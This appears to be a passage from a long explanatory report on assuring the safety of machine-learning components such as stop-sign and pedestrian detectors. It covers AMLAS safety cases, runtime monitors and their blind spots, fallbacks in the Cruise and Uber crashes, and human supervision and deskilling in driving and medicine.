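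Waymo also simulated real fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with its software. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software doesn't make the mistakes that now kill people. But the sample includes only crashes that people failed to avoid, so it can't show whether the software would cause crashes that a person would have avoided, such as driving into a closed lane full of road workers.

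Simulation can also help engineers judge whether an alarm was false. When a monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, nobody can observe whether the car would have crashed without braking. Engineers have to use recorded data to simulate what would have happened, including how other drivers would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad warn that such reconstructions depend on the model used and may be inconclusive, so the count of false alarms is partly an estimate.

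Researchers have not settled how much weight simulated results deserve. Salako and Muhammad cite an argument that scenario tests need firmer rules for when to stop, how to estimate the remaining risk and how to show that a simulator is realistic enough. A simulator could be checked by using it to predict common events before an update goes out, such as injury crashes per million miles in each city, and comparing the predictions with what happens on the road. If it can't predict ordinary rear-end collisions, its results shouldn't reassure anyone about the risk of deaths. A simulator that passes repeatedly would be a reasonable source for the prior belief that Zhao and colleagues' method requires.

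## How is the safety of a component argued before release?

A company can't drive 275 million miles before its first public ride, so it has to rely mainly on evidence from development to argue that its cars are safe. AMLAS, the University of York method, sets out how to build such an argument for a machine-learning component. Hawkins and colleagues published it in 2021, and Paterson and colleagues described it again in 2025 with the stop-sign detector as a worked example. The example's figures are illustrative, and some of the reasoning behind them is flawed.

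### The notation and the six stages

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation, which many industries use, the top goal is a claim, such as "the detector meets its safety requirements on British roads". A strategy explains how that claim divides into smaller ones. Each branch ends in a solution, a piece of evidence such as a test report. Notes at the side record the context and assumptions.

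Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use a similar notation, called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, in the argument templates they wrote for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Each step needs a side claim that explains why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. The stop-sign example lists rain and fog but not snow, and an engineer who had to write "no other weather matters" as the side claim would probably notice the gap.

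AMLAS provides a ready-made argument tree for each of its six stages, with blanks for the system's details. This saves work, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

| Stage | What the engineers produce | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component's job; safety requirements for the component | The component meets those requirements in the stated environment |
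| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for the model, with a check by experts or in simulation | The targets capture what the component must do to be safe |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three separate data sets and a log of how the team made them | The data are good enough for building and testing the model |
| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions and results on the developers' own test data | The developers built the model in a suitable way |
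| 5. Verification | Results of independent tests and, where possible, mathematical proofs | The model meets its targets on data that played no part in development |
| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions about equipment and use; test results from the real equipment | The component still meets its requirements inside the finished system |

Engineers work through the stages alongside development and return to earlier ones when a result isn't good enough. The whole case assumes that an earlier analysis of the complete system, done outside AMLAS, found the right hazards. Paterson and colleagues give an example of that assumption failing. The developers of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer had to revise their list of hazards after the system went into use, because they had not foreseen that it might correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

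A case for one component also can't cover faults elsewhere, such as the wrong priorities that led some of Waymo's cars into closed lanes.

### From missed signs to a single score

To set the scope for the stop-sign detector, the engineers first ask how many stop signs a careful and competent driver misses in 1,000 miles. Dividing that by the number of signs the car will pass over the same distance gives an acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera films each sign many times, so they then work out how many frames the detector must find it in. Hawkins and colleagues add that engineers can set less demanding requirements for a learned component if another part of the system, such as a conventional component, would catch its mistakes.

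Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements, without giving the figures behind them:

- The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- It must report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 per cent of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At 30 miles per hour, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds. In that time, a camera that records ten frames a second films the sign 60 times, so a detector that finds signs in 95 per cent of frames may miss it in about three. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the sign in five particular frames in a row would be 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. But a branch that hides the sign in one frame usually hides it in the next. In the worst case, the detector finds 19 signs in every frame and misses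 the twentieth in all 60, which still averages 95 per cent. If the acceptable rate were one missed sign in 200, this detector's rate of one in 20 would be ten times too high.

Read strictly, the first requirement rules this out because it applies to "any" stop sign, but an average over all the test frames can't show whether the detector meets it. Engineers would do better to set a limit on how often the detector may miss a sign for long enough to matter.

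The second requirement has the same weakness. At ten frames a second, a 1 per cent limit allows up to 360 false frames an hour. If they occur singly, the software that tracks objects can probably ignore them. But if advertising boards cause 36 runs of ten false frames each, the car may brake 36 times for signs that don't exist.

In the second stage, Paterson and colleagues turn all three requirements into one target for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. To calculate this score, engineers first decide which of the detector's boxes are right. They divide the area that the predicted box shares with the true one by the total area that the two boxes cover, and typically accept a result of 0.5 or more. The detector also gives each box a confidence value, and the engineers choose a threshold below which the software ignores a box. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate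 but usually lowers precision, which is the share of reported signs that are real. Average precision combines the two:

average precision = ∫ p(r) dr, from r = 0 to r = 1

Here r is the detection rate and p(r) is the precision at that rate. The "mean" is an average over object types, so it makes no difference for a model that detects only stop signs.

A score of 0.90 does not guarantee that the detector finds 95 per cent of signs. A detector that finds 90 per cent of them with no false reports, and never finds the rest, scores exactly 0.90. It meets the target but misses twice as many signs as the first requirement allows. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar gap for a pedestrian detector tested on images in which the person was partly outside the picture. The detector had an average precision of 0.92 but found only 609 of 778 people, or 78 per cent.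 A lower threshold would have found more people, with more false reports, but a car in use has to work with one threshold.

As in cancer screening, the share of reports that are right also depends on how common the target is. A detector might find 95 per cent of signs and wrongly report one in 1 per cent of the frames that have none. About 99 per cent of its reports would then be right if half the frames contained a sign, but only about half would be right if one frame in 100 did.

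The score does not guarantee the third requirement either. A predicted box with the right shape and centre but half the right area has an overlap of exactly 0.5, so it passes. If the car estimates distance from the size of the box, it will estimate that a sign 80 metres away is about 113 metres away. Paterson and colleagues recognise that engineers must connect the score to the 1.2-metre limit, but they propose to show that a box that fails on overlap also breaks the limit. Engineers need to show the converse, that every box that breaks the limit fails on overlap.

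Paterson and colleagues say that anyone who picks a threshold of 0.90 must show that it satisfies all three requirements. The simplest solution would be to keep the three requirements as separate targets and use the average score only to compare models during development.

### Data in place of a specification

The model must reach its target across a stated range of conditions. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of general light, obstruction of the sign and damage to it, which makes 1,728 combinations. The data requirements include images of every "viable" combination, so someone has to decide which ones can't occur, such as low sun glaring through dense fog, and justify that decision.

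If all 1,728 combinations were viable, 100 images of each would make 172,800 pictures of stop signs. The data must also include equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code, so the engineers would need as many pictures of each of the others. With 100 images per combination, they could measure a detection rate of 95 per cent only to within about four percentage points. A single average across all combinations would be more precise but could hide a low detection rate in one of them.

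AMLAS sorts data requirements under four headings. Relevance means the data resemble the inputs the component will receive in use, and completeness means they cover the listed conditions. Accuracy concerns the labels and measurements, and balance concerns the number of examples of each type.

In the example, relevance is the hardest to achieve, because the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain. The engineers search for signs that don't apply on British roads and remove them. This helps, but it can't add British signs that the German images lack. A model may also learn to expect signs on the right, where most stand in Germany because Germans drive on the right. Flipping the images would move the signs to the left, as in Britain, but would also reverse the word "STOP". A test on British roads would show whether these differences matter.

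The other shortfalls are easier to deal with. Too few images show heavy rain, so the engineers add synthetic ones, and they discard some images of speed limit signs because there are too many. Signs that warn of particular wild animals are rare, so they merge them into one class. To keep the boxes accurate, they train the people who draw them to enclose the whole sign even when something partly hides it, then check a random sample of the work.

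The engineers keep three sets of data apart. Developers use the first to train and tune the model and the second to compare finished candidates. A separate team holds back the third for verification. This third set should contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. It doesn't need to be balanced, because its purpose is to find where the model fails.

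### Learning, proof and installation

In the learning stage, the developers keep a log of the reasons for each design choice. In the example, they choose a widely used type of detector called YOLO ("you only look once") and start from a model trained for a driverless truck, because both vehicles encounter similar roads. They then train many candidates and, from those that meet the requirements, pick one for which no other has both fewer misses and fewer false reports. Because it was picked from many, its results on the developers' test data are probably partly due to luck, which is a good reason to test it again on data the developers have never seen.

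Verification can include mathematical proof as well as tests. Formal verification of a neural network usually aims to prove that small changes to an input don't change the answer:

for every x′ within a distance ε of x, h(x′) = h(x)

Here h is the model, x is a particular image and ε is the size of the change. The proof covers every altered image within that distance, including those nobody tested. But it covers only images near the ones the engineers chose, and only the kind of change they described mathematically. It also shows only that the answer stays the same, so the engineers still have to check that the original answer was right.

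Paterson and colleagues apply this to fog. They want to show that the detector is at least as good at spotting stop signs in fog as a highly competent driver. In their illustrative graph, the score drops below 0.90 once the fog exceeds 0.5 on an artificial scale. If the fog in normal operation stays below that level, the engineers can argue that the detector is robust enough. To complete the argument, they would need to convert 0.5 into a visibility in metres, check that the artificial fog resembles real fog, and measure how well good drivers see signs in it. The company could then use the limit as an operating condition and keep its cars off the road in thicker fog.

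Such proofs take too much computing to work yet for many of the large networks that industry uses. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, add that a yes-or-no proof is often the wrong goal. A network will almost never resist every possible change to every input, and engineers can't tell from a "no" how often it fails. Dong and colleagues estimate the share of wrong answers in each small region of possible inputs, then weight each region by how often its inputs occur in use. This gives a probability of failure in the same form as Pai's. Engineers can compare it with a safety target if they can estimate how often inputs from each region occur.

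The final stage covers installation. The car's computer in the example is less powerful than the developers' machines and needs a compressed model that stores its weights with less precision. Compression can change the model's answers, so the engineers rerun the verification on the car's computer. They also have to redo the fog analysis, because a proof about the original network doesn't apply to the compressed one. The stage also requires a plan for monitoring the component in use.

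### A pedestrian detector in a simulator

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, the York group behind the method, says on its web page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that industries from healthcare to transport have used it since 2022. The method has also informed guidance for Britain's health service and armed forces. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so the best evidence of how the method works comes from research projects.

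Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case, including the software and data, for a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. When radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLO detector checks the camera image for a person. The system exists only in a simulator and is designed for a rural road on a clear day, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for such limited conditions, the safety case needed 34 separate documents, data sets and other products.

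The simulator also made it hard to teach the model what isn't a person, because nothing appears in a scene unless an engineer puts it there. So the team added a second learned model, a filter that rejects objects unlike those in the training images, to keep the car from braking for harmless shapes. The table compares the independent test results with two of the written requirements, both for distances up to 80 metres.

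| Requirement as written | Detector alone | Detector with filter |
|---|---|---|
| False detections in no more than 0.1% of images | 0.21%: fails | 0.015%: passes |
| No more than one miss in five frames, in 99% of sequences | 99.87%: passes | 97.7%: fails |

Neither version meets both requirements. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system with the filter does, because, perhaps by mistake, they used a threshold of 97 per cent instead of 99 for the second requirement in their results tables.

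The filter removed 307 false detections within 80 metres but added 2,762 misses, or nine for each false detection it removed. Of those misses, 2,546 involved one figure, a male construction worker, whom the filter rejected in about 4 per cent of frames. A businesswoman in the same tests accounted for only 13. The training images included no construction workers, so the filter probably treated the unfamiliar clothes as a sign that the object wasn't a person. The full system continues to reject any object that the filter has rejected once, so after a single error the car could fail to respond to a road worker and hit them.

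The tests of the complete system did not expose this problem. They covered 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, position, direction and speed. The team aimed to include every pair of settings, but six kinds of pedestrian and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, too many for 25 tests. Only one test had a pedestrian coming straight towards the car. In that test, the car was travelling at 16 metres per second and hit the pedestrian at 15.99. The test still counted as a success because the car only had to begin braking.

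Outsiders can find these faults because Borg and colleagues published everything, which makes the case more useful than many with tidier results. The faults suggest that a careful team following a good method can still miss a lot.

### Sepsis treatment and wildfire alerts

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends how much fluid and blood-pressure-raising medication to give patients with sepsis. The system learns by reinforcement, looking for the choices that earn the most reward. The original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

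There is no agreed best treatment for sepsis, so the team specified what the system should avoid. Doctors helped define four unsafe choices, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure, or the largest dose of fluid to someone who already had too much. The team then retrained the model with a penalty for each. In past hospital records, clinicians made one of the four choices at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, or 2.2 per cent. The original model recommended them 20,079 times and the retrained one 18,929 times, 12 per cent fewer than the clinicians.

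The study by Festor and colleagues shows well how to turn a hazard into a requirement, but it is weak evidence that the system is safer than doctors. The team counted the unsafe choices in the same records it used for training. Some of the doctors' "unsafe" choices were probably deliberate, for example when a patient was dying or had another condition that called for unusual treatment. The retrained model also still recommended the four unsafe choices almost 19,000 times, although a few lines of ordinary code could block them all. The team did not carry out the data and deployment stages, and it calls for more work before clinical use.

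Hawkins and others applied all six stages to software that detects wildfires from a satellite. According to Paterson and colleagues, the argument focused on two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one. The satellite mission was simulated, so this case too has not yet been tested in real conditions.

Paterson and colleagues say they are still evaluating the method through case studies. They also list basic open questions, including how to choose precise measures for safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds. The stop-sign score and the German images are examples of both problems.

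### Do safety cases invite one-sided reasoning?

The main objection to safety cases is that they encourage the bias towards favourable evidence described earlier, because the people who write them set out to prove a system safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* recounts that Charles Haddon-Cave's official review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and described a "culture of paper safety". Haddon-Cave found that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

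Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, argued that a prescribed process avoids this bias. Engineers who must follow set steps can't choose which information to give a regulator or leave out negative evidence. This is an advantage, but it probably doesn't remove the bias, because people still have to interpret the results of each step. A fixed process can also miss hazards that its designers didn't foresee, especially with a new technology.

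Leveson went further in an earlier paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), and claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in a review with the same title, called this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence by itself, because drilling at sea is dangerous under any rules and Britain introduced safety cases for offshore platforms in response to the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988.

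Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, two of whom helped to develop AMLAS, reject some of the objections to safety cases but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. They add that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective or worth their cost. This is a fair argument against singling out safety cases for criticism, but it gives little reason to trust them.

A better reply is to search deliberately for defeaters, as Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in *Assurance 2.0*. Bloomfield and colleagues build on this by suggesting that engineers write a counter-case arguing that the claim is false. They tried the approach in workshops where outside experts looked for weaknesses in the team's templates.

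For the stop-sign detector, someone writing a counter-case might argue that the car will run more stop signs in Britain than a careful driver would. They would look for stop signs that the detector missed in every frame, test the detector on British roads and point out that a score of 0.90 permits too many misses. In the pedestrian case, someone assigned to defeat the argument would have had good reason to compare each result with the original wording of its requirement.

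The reply works only if the people who look for defeaters want to find them. Engineers whose bonus depends on the release date can write a weak counter-case and then defeat it, which makes the main case look stronger than it is. It is therefore better to have an independent team look for defeaters, as it is for verification. Even after a sincere search, it may be unclear how much doubt remains. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence from defeaters as a research topic, and expect that in many cases engineers will have to judge whether each doubt still matters.

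### Safety cases for newer AI systems

AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning. Paterson and colleagues do not apply it to generative AI such as large language models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why existing safety cases suit such models poorly. Developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, so they can't list its functions beforehand. For many tasks there is no agreed right answer to test against. And when a hospital or company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may change that model without notice.

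Lee and colleagues propose reusable arguments for these situations. For example, where there is no right answer, the developer can claim that the new system adds no significant risk compared with the people or software it replaces. This is often the most practical claim, but it needs a fixed baseline. If each version may be up to 2 per cent worse than the previous one, the system could be 22 per cent worse than the original after ten updates. The paper's case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, so it doesn't test the approach on a system whose errors could injure someone.

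Vision-language-action (VLA) models combine camera images with written or spoken instructions and produce driving actions. A passenger might tell a car that uses such a model to reverse when a child is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the safety argument into two main claims, that the car rejects dangerous instructions and that it carries out safe ones. The second claim is necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first.

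Each claim is supported by smaller claims about particular situations, drawn from a list of nine that includes changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. This approach was tested on SimLingo, a research model that drives in a simulator. The list is a sensible start, but it covers the car's movements better than the requests people might make. The request "Follow that ambulance" could involve overtaking, speeding up and passing a red light within a minute, and each part may be safe or dangerous depending on the traffic. The side claim that the nine situations cover everything that matters would be very hard to defend.

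## What protects people when the component is wrong?

A safety case covers the failures that somebody thought of, and some of the others will reach the road or the ward. Whether they hurt anyone depends on the rest of the system, which has to notice that something is wrong and then do something safer. *RoboMonitor* (2026) reports how often both steps worked for a packing robot over 40 runs. The robot failed 18 times. A monitor noticed 15 of the failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of those:

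share of failures put right = share noticed × share of those recovered = 15/18 × 13/15 = 72 per cent

Both steps worked fairly well, at 83 and 87 per cent, but more than a quarter of the failures still got through. A packing robot can often try again, but a car that has failed to detect a pedestrian may not get a second attempt.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks, during use, whether the component or its inputs are still within safe limits. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues tried three monitors on software that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands (*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, 2026). One uses other instruments to check that the aircraft is on an approved approach path. Another rejects an image if its brightness, colour or amount of detail is more extreme than in nearly all the training images. The third checks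 the numbers the detector computes just before its answer, and rejects a detection if they fall outside the range recorded for correct detections.

Engineers can also run several models and reject an image when the models disagree, or check the output against simple rules. A runway can't jump from one side of the picture to the other between two frames, for example. The model's own confidence score is the easiest to monitor, but networks often give wrong answers very high scores.

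The runway detector made an error on 20 per cent of the 2,212 test images. The table shows how many of those errors each monitor caught, and how many images it rejected in total.

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of all images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approach path | 23% | 21% |
| Image | 20% | 19% |
| Inside the detector | 20% | 11% |
| All three together | 48% | 41% |

Catching half the errors is little better than chance, because rejecting 41 per cent of the images at random would catch about 41 per cent of the errors. Among the images that all three monitors accepted, the detector was still wrong on 18 per cent. Only the monitor inside the detector did clearly better than chance. But the approach-path monitor is meant to reject any approach the software isn't approved for, whether or not the software could handle it. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too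 many good images for safety-critical use.

They also tested the monitors on deliberately spoiled images. With even a little random noise, the image monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8 per cent of the images. With a moderate blur like frosted glass, the detector's errors nearly doubled, to 39 per cent of images. The image monitor rejected 19 per cent of the blurred images, the same as for clean images, and caught only 16 per cent of the errors. The blur presumably changed the properties that the monitor measures too little to trigger a rejection.

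### Familiar and unfamiliar failures

A monitor's average score can hide this kind of weakness. In an invented example, a monitor catches 95 per cent of failures on familiar inputs and 40 per cent on unfamiliar ones.

| | Familiar failures caught | Unfamiliar failures caught | All failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| In testing | 95 of 100 | 4 of 10 | 99 of 110, or 90% |
| In use | 95 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 135 of 200, or 68% |

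The monitor is the same in both rows, but it misses 65 failures in use and only 11 in testing. Tests tend to contain few unfamiliar failures because engineers can only test with the images they have. Fixing known faults means a larger share of the remaining failures will be unfamiliar, so the monitor's overall score can fall while the component improves.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) measured a gap of this kind in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. Their monitor predicts when a detector has missed a person. It compares the detector's internal description of an image with that of a second, general-purpose vision model, and rejects the image if the two don't match. They set it to reject about 5 per cent of the familiar images in which the detector had found everyone.

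The monitor worked well on familiar photographs, where it cut the share of people missed in the accepted images by more than half, from 35.7 to 15.5 per cent. On six unfamiliar kinds of image, the share fell only from 70.9 to 65.8 per cent. Some of these, such as cartoons and tattoos, matter little for driving, but even on images of rain, snow and fog the share fell by only about one-sixth, from 33.9 to 28.6 per cent.

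The monitor still had an area under the curve of 0.80 for unfamiliar images, compared with 0.93 for familiar ones, so a monitor can have a respectable summary score and provide very little protection. The paper's conclusion also claims that the detector finds 85 per cent of people in accepted images of both kinds, but its results show 34 per cent for the unfamiliar ones.

Engineers can't correct for a failure detector's lower score on new tasks by subtracting a fixed amount, because the size of the drop varies. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a standard method for spotting unusual inputs scored 0.78 at predicting a robot's failures on familiar kitchen tasks and 0.63 on new ones, where guessing would score 0.5. In another set-up, with cubes, it scored 0.68 on both familiar and new tasks.

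A better approach is to keep a separate record for each situation, as Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose. They divide the operating conditions into combinations such as "fog at dawn or dusk" and count the detector's successes and failures in each. With their default settings, the estimate for a situation is

expected detection rate = (found + 1) / (found + missed + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 in the formula start every estimate at 50 per cent and matter less as evidence builds up. In a test on American road images, the detector found 65 per cent of people both overall and on clear days, and 58 per cent at night in rain. In fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22, which gives an estimate of (5 + 1) / (22 + 2), or 25 per cent. With only 22 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 45 per cent, so CUBICS attaches a measure of uncertainty to each estimate.

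A company can use CUBICS to decide which conditions to test further and which to keep its cars out of until then, but CUBICS doesn't raise an alarm when the detector misses someone. It also depends on knowing which situation the car was in. When Herd and colleagues wrongly attributed some clear-day results to fog, the estimate for fog rose visibly because there were so few real fog cases to outweigh them. Like a simulator, CUBICS covers only situations that somebody has thought of.

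### Fallbacks and shared causes

When a monitor rejects the component's output, the system needs a fallback. It might rely on a second sensor, hand control to a simpler program that engineers can check line by line, or stop the car. These are forms of redundancy, which means having more than one way to do the same job. Redundancy helps only to the extent that they fail at different times.

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 times. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same obstacle once in a million times. But if one miss in 20 has a cause that affects both sensors, such as thick slush on the front of the car, both will miss it about once in 20,000 times, or 50 times as often. A third sensor in the same place would hardly help. Two learned models on separate computers can also fail together if neither was trained on images of road workers.

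A fallback can also depend on the same information that misled the main system. This happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, in the crash that led Cruise to take its driverless taxis off the road. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked but hit her at about 18.6 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, the taxi began its fallback of pulling over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. These figures come from an analysis that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent and later published (Cruise, 2024).

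The taxi was following its fallback procedure when it pulled over. After a crash, the software chose whether to stay put or move out of traffic, partly based on the point of impact. It inferred that point from where its tracking system had last placed the other object. But the system had just lost track of the pedestrian, because she was lying so close to the car that its lidar (laser sensors) could detect only her raised leg. The software concluded that she had been beside the car and that this was a side impact, for which the response was to pull over. For a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was meant to end up, but the software didn't recognise this because of a mistake in its map.

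Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed, so a spare computer or a spare set of brakes would have made no difference. A much simpler check ended the dragging. The car was programmed to stop when one wheel turned at a different speed from the others, as it did here. This check didn't depend on recognising a person, so it worked even though the tracking had failed, but it stopped the car several seconds too late.

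*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) criticises the industry's term for the goal of such manoeuvres, a "minimal risk condition". Despite the name, it means only that the car has come to a stable stop. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed permission from remote staff before it moved again. The staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already pulling over by then.

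Waiting is also risky, as the crash around a stopped Waymo on a freeway showed. But on a city street, the case for staying put is strong when a car has just hit something it can no longer detect. Exponent also concluded that an attentive driver would have found out what had happened before driving on.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and wrote new software that would have kept the car still. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company estimated that the same fault could lead to a crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total. If the estimate is right, the chance of seeing no such crash over that distance was between 61 and 95 per cent, so a clean record would have been almost no evidence that the fallback was safe. In general, fallbacks are used much less often than the systems they protect, so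 engineers have to trigger them deliberately in simulators and on test tracks.

### Why supervision gets harder as systems improve

Many systems rely on a person as the fallback. Suppose a self-driving car needs its driver to step in once every 10,000 miles. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the driver watches for about 330 hours, or two months of full-time work, between interventions. Looking away for a moment almost never has consequences, so the driver gradually comes to believe it is safe. If the car becomes ten times more reliable, the time between interventions grows to nearly two years of full-time work.

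A driver's inattention can cancel out an improvement in the car. If a car makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 trips and its driver misses 5 per cent of those mistakes, one trip in 20,000 goes wrong. If the car improves to one mistake in 10,000 trips but the driver gets bored and misses half of them, the rate is the same.

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the operator had been at the wheel for about 19 minutes. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on a mobile device. Less than five months before the crash, Uber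 had cut the number of safety drivers in each test car to one.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. It repeatedly changed its classification of her and recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, as Smart Cities Dive reports. Uber had switched off the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically. *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash, says the system alerted the operator one second after recognising the emergency. That left about 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 40 miles per hour travels less than four metres.

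Nobody can take over in that time. According to Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash, a typical driver takes 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, before the car begins to slow down. An alert at the 1.2-second mark would also have come too late. The operator could have helped only by watching the road all along, and the NTSB named her failure to do so as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little to stop them from becoming complacent. That seems right, because Uber relied mainly on one person's attention to protect against a fault in its software, but gave her a job in which attention was hard to sustain.

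Airports partly address this problem by occasionally adding an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a harmless bag, which keeps the staff alert and measures how many weapons they miss. A car company can't stage emergencies on a public road so easily, but it can use a camera to check where the driver is looking.

### Loss of skill and wrong advice

A person who watches closely may still lose the skill to step in. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly measured this in medicine. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four Polish centres. In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent in the examinations they did without AI.

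The drop of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But this was not a randomised trial, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, and doctors may have used AI for the cases in which they most expected to find something. Some evidence also points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) followed six doctors after their training and found that those who had trained with AI did better in later examinations. Both results could be true if AI shows beginners what to look for and lets experts look less carefully, but six doctors are too few to settle the question.

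Wrong advice can do more immediate harm. In a randomised experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to work out why patients were struggling to breathe. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that overpredicted pneumonia in patients over 80. Showing some of the clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on should have exposed the bias, but it didn't significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

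The experiment used written cases, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients, or more rushed. Either way, a clinician who can overrule the software is a weaker safeguard than one who would have reached the right answer without it.

### When people and AI do better together

A human check also gives less protection when the person's errors share a cause with the program's. Suppose a doctor and a program each miss 10 per cent of cancers, and the hospital follows up every patient whom either flags. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 1 per cent. If the doctor sees the program's "all clear" first and therefore overlooks half of the cancers the program missed, together they miss 5 per cent. That is still fewer than either would miss alone, although the hospital also has to follow up the false alarms from both.

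Real teams can show such gains. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that, in several randomised trials, doctors using AI found adenomas, especially very small ones, in more patients than doctors working without it. They also removed 39 per cent more growths of a usually harmless kind. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of ordinary practice have cast doubt on the benefit. Like the Swedish breast-screening trial, the randomised trials didn't test the software alone, so they can't show whether the team does better than the software.

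In 2022, Christian Leibig and colleagues compared software with radiologists in a simulation that used German mammograms. The software did worse than the radiologists when it judged every scan. When it decided only the scans it was confident about and left the rest to a radiologist, the combination raised the share of cancers found by 2.6 percentage points over radiologists alone, with fewer false alarms. This works because the software and the radiologists find different scans difficult. It also relies on the software's confidence as a runtime monitor, which may fail on scans from an unfamiliar machine.

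In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to outperform the people alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is probably because people who know the task well can tell when to overrule the AI, while others reject its correct answers and accept its mistakes.

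A hospital can make doctors more likely to catch the software's mistakes by asking them to record their own opinion before they see the software's, at least in difficult cases. This takes time, and hospitals often buy the software to save time. The hospital can also have doctors do some examinations without AI and track how much they find. That would keep them in practice and show how well they could cope when the software was wrong or unavailable.

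## Who decides that the evidence is enough, before and after release?

No test, safety case or fallback removes all doubt about a learned component, so somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. The FDA decides this for most American medical devices before a hospital can buy them. For an American driverless car, the manufacturer decides first, some states then require a permit, and the federal regulator mostly acts after something has gone wrong. These bodies can reach different decisions on the same evidence because they can mean different things by "safe enough".

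### Four standards and one fleet

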